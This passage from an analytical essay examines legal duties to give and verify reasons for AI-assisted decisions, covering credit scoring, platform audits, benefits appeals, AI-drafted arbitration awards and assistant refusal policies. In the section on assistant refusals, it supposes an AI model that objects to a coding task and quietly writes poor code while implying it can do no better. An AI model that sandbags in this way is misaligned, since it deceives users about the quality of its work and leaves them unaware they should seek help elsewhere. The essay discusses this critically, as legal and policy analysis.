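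The largest gap is the lack of a duty to explain why similar cases were treated differently. Discrimination laws protect people from unequal treatment on particular grounds, but no duty in the table lets a refused borrower point to an accepted applicant with the same finances and demand to know what was different. The German ruling goes a small way towards this by requiring SCHUFA to explain large differences between one person's own scores.

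European and British law let people state their case, usually after a decision has gone against them, but do not expressly require the reply to address their main points. National law may require more of public authorities, as Canadian courts do, but a customer refused by a bank cannot rely on this.

### Who checks that the explanation is true

None of these laws prescribes a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the decision process. The Viennese court that referred CK's case to the Court of Justice had signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false, and worried that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give incorrect ones. Its expert recommended giving CK her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have had to supply scores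 calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It required a true explanation but did not give CK the means to verify it herself. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, so an authority could order counterfactual tests. However, it does not have to do so each time someone doubts an explanation.

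Other laws provide for some outside inspection. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for independent audits every year, and these cover the duty to give reasons. An auditor could take a sample of removed posts, change the feature that each statement of reasons cites, and rerun the classifier to see whether its decision changes. But an auditor could also check only that each statement contains the required items, and a false statement could easily pass that check. The AI Act lets authorities that protect fundamental rights request technical testing of a high-risk system if its documentation is not enough to show whether someone has broken the law. Such testing could reveal that a model responds to surnames, but its purpose is to find violations of rights, not to check refusal letters.

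American lenders must generally keep records for 25 months, including applications, the information used to evaluate them, and the reasons given for decisions. These records would help someone test the reasons later, but the rule does not mention the software that evaluated the applications, which a tester would need to rerun a decision.

A court could solve part of this problem and the trade-secret problem together by having an independent expert, bound by confidentiality, test the company's model. The expert would change data in the person's file, run it through the model, and report whether the results matched the explanation. The person would learn whether the company had told the truth without seeing the formula. But the expert would need the version of the model that made the decision, and in CK's case that version was more than five years old by the time the Court of Justice ruled.

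## When reasons may be short or withheld, and who answers for them

CK waited years for an explanation she was legally entitled to. Many people who lose in court never receive an explanation, and the law allows this. Juries announce only a verdict. The US Supreme Court rejects thousands of petitions a year, almost always without explanation. Some American appeal courts uphold a ruling with the single word "affirmed".

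### Why courts sometimes stay silent

In 1950, Justice Frankfurter explained why the Supreme Court does not give reasons for refusing to hear a case. Even brief reasons would take more time than the Court had, and the justices often voted to refuse the same case for different reasons. The losing party has usually had a reasoned decision from a lower court already, so only the refusal to review it goes unexplained.

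Juries withhold their reasons partly so that jurors can speak freely to each other. In England, a juror who reveals the jury's discussions can go to prison. Withholding reasons also helps to end a dispute, because the loser has less to attack.

In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that a jury need not give reasons for a conviction if the defendant can still understand why he was convicted, for example from the judge's directions and from precise questions that the jury had to answer. A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of murder after answering 32 questions. Only four concerned him, and they were too vague for him to tell which evidence had persuaded the jury, so the Court found his trial unfair.

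A language model can write reasons in seconds, so the work of writing them is no longer much of an argument for shortening or withholding them. In Brazil, the INACIA system uses a language model to select cases for review and, according to *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, is instructed to give specific reasons for each classification. Checking reasons still takes a lot of work, however. An authority may need an official, or dozens of reruns, to find out whether a three-page generated letter is true. That is a fair argument for keeping letters short, but not for leaving out the grounds of the decision.

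In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) would excuse simple or minor decisions from full explanation. If a camera films a driver going through a red light, a brief description of the scene is enough, and the driver can check it against the film. Software can also decide an application for a sport fishing license, provided the applicant can appeal to a person without much delay or travel. Pasquale thinks few official decisions are this simple and minor.

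The argument that confidentiality protects free discussion applies to officials who debate a case among themselves, but software has no colleagues to debate with. The argument is still a reason for some caution about publishing a model's reasoning traces. If an operator trained its model to write traces that applicants would like to read, auditors might learn less from them. The operator could show the traces only to auditors and still give applicants the grounds for its decision.

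Finality is a weaker argument for withholding reasons in automated decisions than in jury verdicts. A jury decides after a full trial, while most automated refusals are made without a hearing. A jury's mistake also affects one case, but an automated system may repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

Courts also lose something when they give no reasons, since a one-word "affirmed" does not normally set a precedent. But in *Trump v Boyle* (2025), the US Supreme Court told lower courts to take account of its interim orders in similar cases, even though it often explains such orders briefly or not at all. A lower court then has to guess which facts mattered. Staff at a benefits office that gave no reasons for its decisions would have the same problem.

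### When an assistant refuses a request

AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT also refuse requests. Users are not usually entitled to an assistant's help in the way a family may be entitled to housing. They can often get help elsewhere if they know the assistant has refused.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi quotes and broadly approves a passage that lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining if it considers this prudent. Claude must still make clear that it is not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". If it agrees to do all or part of a task, it should either do its best or show where it is falling short. The January 2026 text also asks Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic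 acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document intends.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes as its formal framework for model behavior (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Under the 2025 versions, the assistant should be open about not fully carrying out an instruction and give its reason when appropriate. It may leave out a full explanation that could itself do harm, for example by showing someone how to get around a safeguard against biological weapons.

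When OpenAI released one of these versions, it intended the document to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. An assistant can therefore name the ground for a refusal without going into detail, much as a judge can cite a section of a statute. If someone asks for help growing a dangerous virus, the assistant can reply, "I don't help people make viruses more dangerous," which gives the ground and reveals nothing useful. If it replied that the fourth step of their plan would make the virus spread more easily, it would tell them which step matters. A tenant who wants help with a letter to a landlord poses no such risk, so an assistant that refuses should explain why.

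An assistant may be wrong about why it refused a request, so refusing without an explanation has the advantage of not misleading the user about the cause. If the assistant cites a rule about medical advice when a single alarming word caused the refusal, the user may rewrite the whole request and leave the word in.

Hiding a refusal is worse than leaving out the reason, because a user who doesn't know they were refused has no cause to object or look elsewhere. In the passage Zvi quotes, for example, Anthropic asks Claude not to deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it can do no better. If an assistant objected to a programming task and quietly wrote poor code, the user might blame their own instructions and never try another assistant.

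These rules suit a general assistant that people can easily replace. If a benefits office makes an assistant the only way to apply, a refusal to process someone's form in effect decides their claim, and they need the reasons any other refused claimant would need.

### Reasons with nobody behind them

A judge who gives reasons puts their name to them. Pasquale objects that when a language model writes the reasons for a decision, there may be nobody who has reasoned about the case.

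His main example is a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in unemployment benefit appeals. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The system would read the hearing transcript and documents, recommend approving, denying or changing the claim, and supply its own analysis. A human official, called a referee, would review the recommendation and sign or revise it.

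Some people compare such a system to a clerk who drafts memos for a judge. Pasquale rejects the comparison because a clerk has some experience of the world the case comes from, while generative AI only predicts the next piece of text. That difference doesn't settle whether the reasons are good. A clerk who has never lost a job can still write a sound memo about unemployment, and a reader can check a legal argument without knowing how its author produced it.

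Pasquale's legal argument is stronger. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case, First Nations women challenged a proposed development on land they considered sacred, but did not want to disclose their grounds publicly. The law required a government minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary. Justice Kiefel explained that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations. Justice Burchett accepted that assistants could help the minister find out what the material contained, but said the minister had to weigh it himself.

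Pasquale admits that ministers cannot read everything. The submissions in one later case ran to more than 700 pages. He wants the decision-maker to consider at least the arguments that could change the result. If there are too many cases for that, he wants more people to share the work.

Judges increasingly use language models. In *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, Hendrickx (2024) mentions a Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT in 2023 about whether an autistic child's parents were entitled to healthcare benefits. She also cites a survey covering more than 90 countries, in which 6% to 9% of judges reported using a chatbot for work daily or weekly. Hendrickx finds that generative AI can strengthen or weaken the legitimacy of judgments. A judge who uses an AI draft to test their own view has still considered the case, whereas one who copies the draft may not have.

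One reply to the objection is that reasons get their force from institutions, not from anyone's conviction. A panel's opinion binds later courts even if no judge on the panel would have written it alone, and a judge's precedents still bind after the judge has died. A housing authority can likewise honor the reasons in its letter, correct them, or defend them in court, no matter who or what drafted them. If the authority promises in the letter that a family will qualify once it has sold its house, the family can hold the authority to that promise whether or not anyone believed it.

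This reply explains how a model's reasons can bind an institution, but an institution can answer questions only through people. If a family asks why the inspector's report outweighed the builder's letter and nobody at the authority has read either, the authority can only ask the model again. The family also had a right to have a person consider its evidence, and the authority's promise to stand by the model's reasons does not replace that.

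It also matters which institution has to answer. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. Those organizations often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. A small housing authority should still answer to the families it refuses, since they have no dealings with its supplier. But it needs a contract that requires the supplier to answer its questions, because the supplier may be the only one who knows how the model changed between two refusals.

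### Signing a machine's recommendation

A person's signature on an AI-drafted decision does not show that the person did the reasoning. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled a sole arbitrator's award in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), an AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that this appears to have been the first time a state court set aside an AI-drafted award.

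Extracts translated by Sookman (2026) show that the court relied on the maxim "he who decides must hear". If a language model effectively decides the case, the person who heard the parties has not decided it. The court did not ban AI. Fasken notes that using AI in minor ways or on secondary issues would not justify annulling an award, but that handing it the decision or failing to verify its reasoning could.

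The invented citations made this arbitrator's reliance on AI easy to prove. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect AI use without such obvious mistakes. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* describes an American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which the losing party alleged that the arbitrator had used AI to draft his decision. The court dismissed the challenge because it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether using AI in this way would have been improper.

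The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks that a human reviewer must be informed and independent, not merely present. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that reviewers need permission to disagree and the practical power to do so in the time they have. Nevada's five-minute target would be hard to reconcile with this, because a referee who spent all five minutes reading a 60-page transcript would have five seconds a page.

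*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) considers what English law requires of an official in this position. The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved, so Huq turns to an older duty to make inquiries. It comes from the *Tameside* case of 1976, in which a newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education minister doubted that the council could choose the next year's pupils in time and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to abolish selection.

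Lord Diplock examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could manage reasonably well without them. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must likewise find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case. If the system classifies a family's home as fit to live in, the official needs some reason to think it can do this accurately from an inspector's notes.

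English courts do not enforce this duty strictly. An authority mostly decides what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is sufficient for AI, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more irrational it is to know nothing about its reliability. That is plausible for an authority that has done no testing. But an authority that has its supplier's test results might easily satisfy a court, even if nobody had tested the system on local applications.

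The duty also concerns what the official knew, not how carefully they read a particular file. Pasquale discusses a proposal for "thoughtfulness audits" of officials who may be signing without thinking. Adam Samaha, the scholar who considered the idea, pointed out that rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify, that audits cost money, and that the people able to order them may not want to.

An authority could address part of the problem by testing whether its officials catch mistakes. It could add 50 drafts with known errors to an official's normal work, and intercept them before they reach an applicant. An official who catches 45 of them is reviewing the drafts, while one who catches three is doing little more than signing them. How often officials agree with the system is weak evidence of careful review, because an official who accepts 98% of its recommendations may be reading carefully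 if 98% of them are right.

### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association has built human sign-off into its AI arbitrator. The procedure below combines the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version of 18 February, with the fuller description in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

1. Both sides agree to use the process and submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
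2. The AI summarizes this material, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties comment on it.
4. The AI summarizes the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyzes the issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, then signs and issues the award.

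The steps for checking summaries address part of the problem in *Tickner*. A builder who claims that rain delayed a project can correct a summary that mentions only a late start, so the arbitrator gets an account that the builder has seen. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the analysis treats the rain as irrelevant, the builder learns this only from the final award, and only if the arbitrator keeps that reasoning in it.

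The association insists that only the human arbitrator decides the case, but under its rules the parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision" that the human reviews. The court in Shenzhen uses the opposite order, in which the judge decides first and a language model then writes reasons in support. In the association's process, the same system produces the provisional result and the reasons, so they may fit together better. But the arbitrator could still sign for a different reason, or only because they trust the draft.

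In the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a supporter of the project prefers not to believe that arbitrators will rubber-stamp drafts, and expects them to be especially vigilant because they are taking part in an important experiment. That may well be true of the first few cases, but pay could become a problem later. Bringing a claim costs $2,500, which covers both the association's fee and the arbitrator's pay. If an arbitrator charged $400 an hour, the full $2,500 would cover about six hours of work.

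According to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the human arbitrator is responsible for mistakes because AI does not bring professional responsibility or institutional accountability as a human does. Under the rules, however, neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for anything they do in the case, and the parties agree not to call them as witnesses. Judges have similar protection, but the rules mean that a losing party cannot ask how much of the award the arbitrator wrote.

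After the award, a party has ten business days to request the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot revisit the decision itself. Parties in an English court can ask the judge to add to inadequate reasons, but these rules do not allow that. The parties chose this process and may have wanted finality. Someone refused by a public authority did not choose the process, so the authority could not adopt the same restrictions.

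There is a reasonable case for keeping the drafts private. Courts do not publish clerks' drafts, and a losing party who learned that the arbitrator had reversed the AI's preliminary decision would be more likely to keep contesting the result. The association could keep individual drafts private and still publish how often arbitrators change the outcome or the main reasons. Those figures, together with the results of a test using planted errors, would give parties better evidence than a supporter's optimism.

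### What an appeal needs from the record

A party can get copies of case documents on the association's platform, unless the association considers them privileged or confidential. The rules do not provide for identifying which version of the AI drafted an award or for running the case again, both of which an appeal against an automated public decision would need.

Suppose a claimant in Nevada tells a benefits hearing "I didn't quit", but the transcript reads "I did quit". The AI recommends denying benefits because she left her job voluntarily, and the referee signs. She would need the following records to appeal effectively:

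| Record | What the appeal body can find out |
|---|---|
| The reasons she received, with the date | Whether the department has since changed its reasons |
| Everything the system received, including the transcript, its instructions and any past decisions it looked up | Whether it worked from the wrong facts |
| The recording of the hearing | Whether the transcript is accurate |
| The model version and its settings | Whether a new run would use the same system |
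| The AI's draft and the referee's changes | Whether the referee noticed or added anything |
| A means of running the case again | Whether correcting the transcript changes the recommendation |

If the same version recommends a denial in 19 of 20 runs with the original transcript and in 2 of 20 with the corrected one, the missing "n't" probably caused the denial. If it still recommends a denial in 19 runs with the corrected transcript, the system had another ground that her letter did not mention.

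Many authorities will use a model that runs on its supplier's computers, and the supplier may withdraw it before an appeal begins. The authority's contract should require the supplier to keep each version until the time for appeals has passed, and to run test files on it when an appeal body asks. If the old version is no longer available, the appeal body should decide the claim afresh and give the original recommendation no weight.

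An appeal body that rehears the whole claim often doesn't need the model, because it can listen to the recording and decide for itself whether the claimant quit. Other reviewers have less freedom. Pasquale quotes a warning that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the appeal referee's, so a factual mistake that a referee signed without noticing could survive. The more a court defers to the official who signed, the more it needs a record of what the official actually considered.
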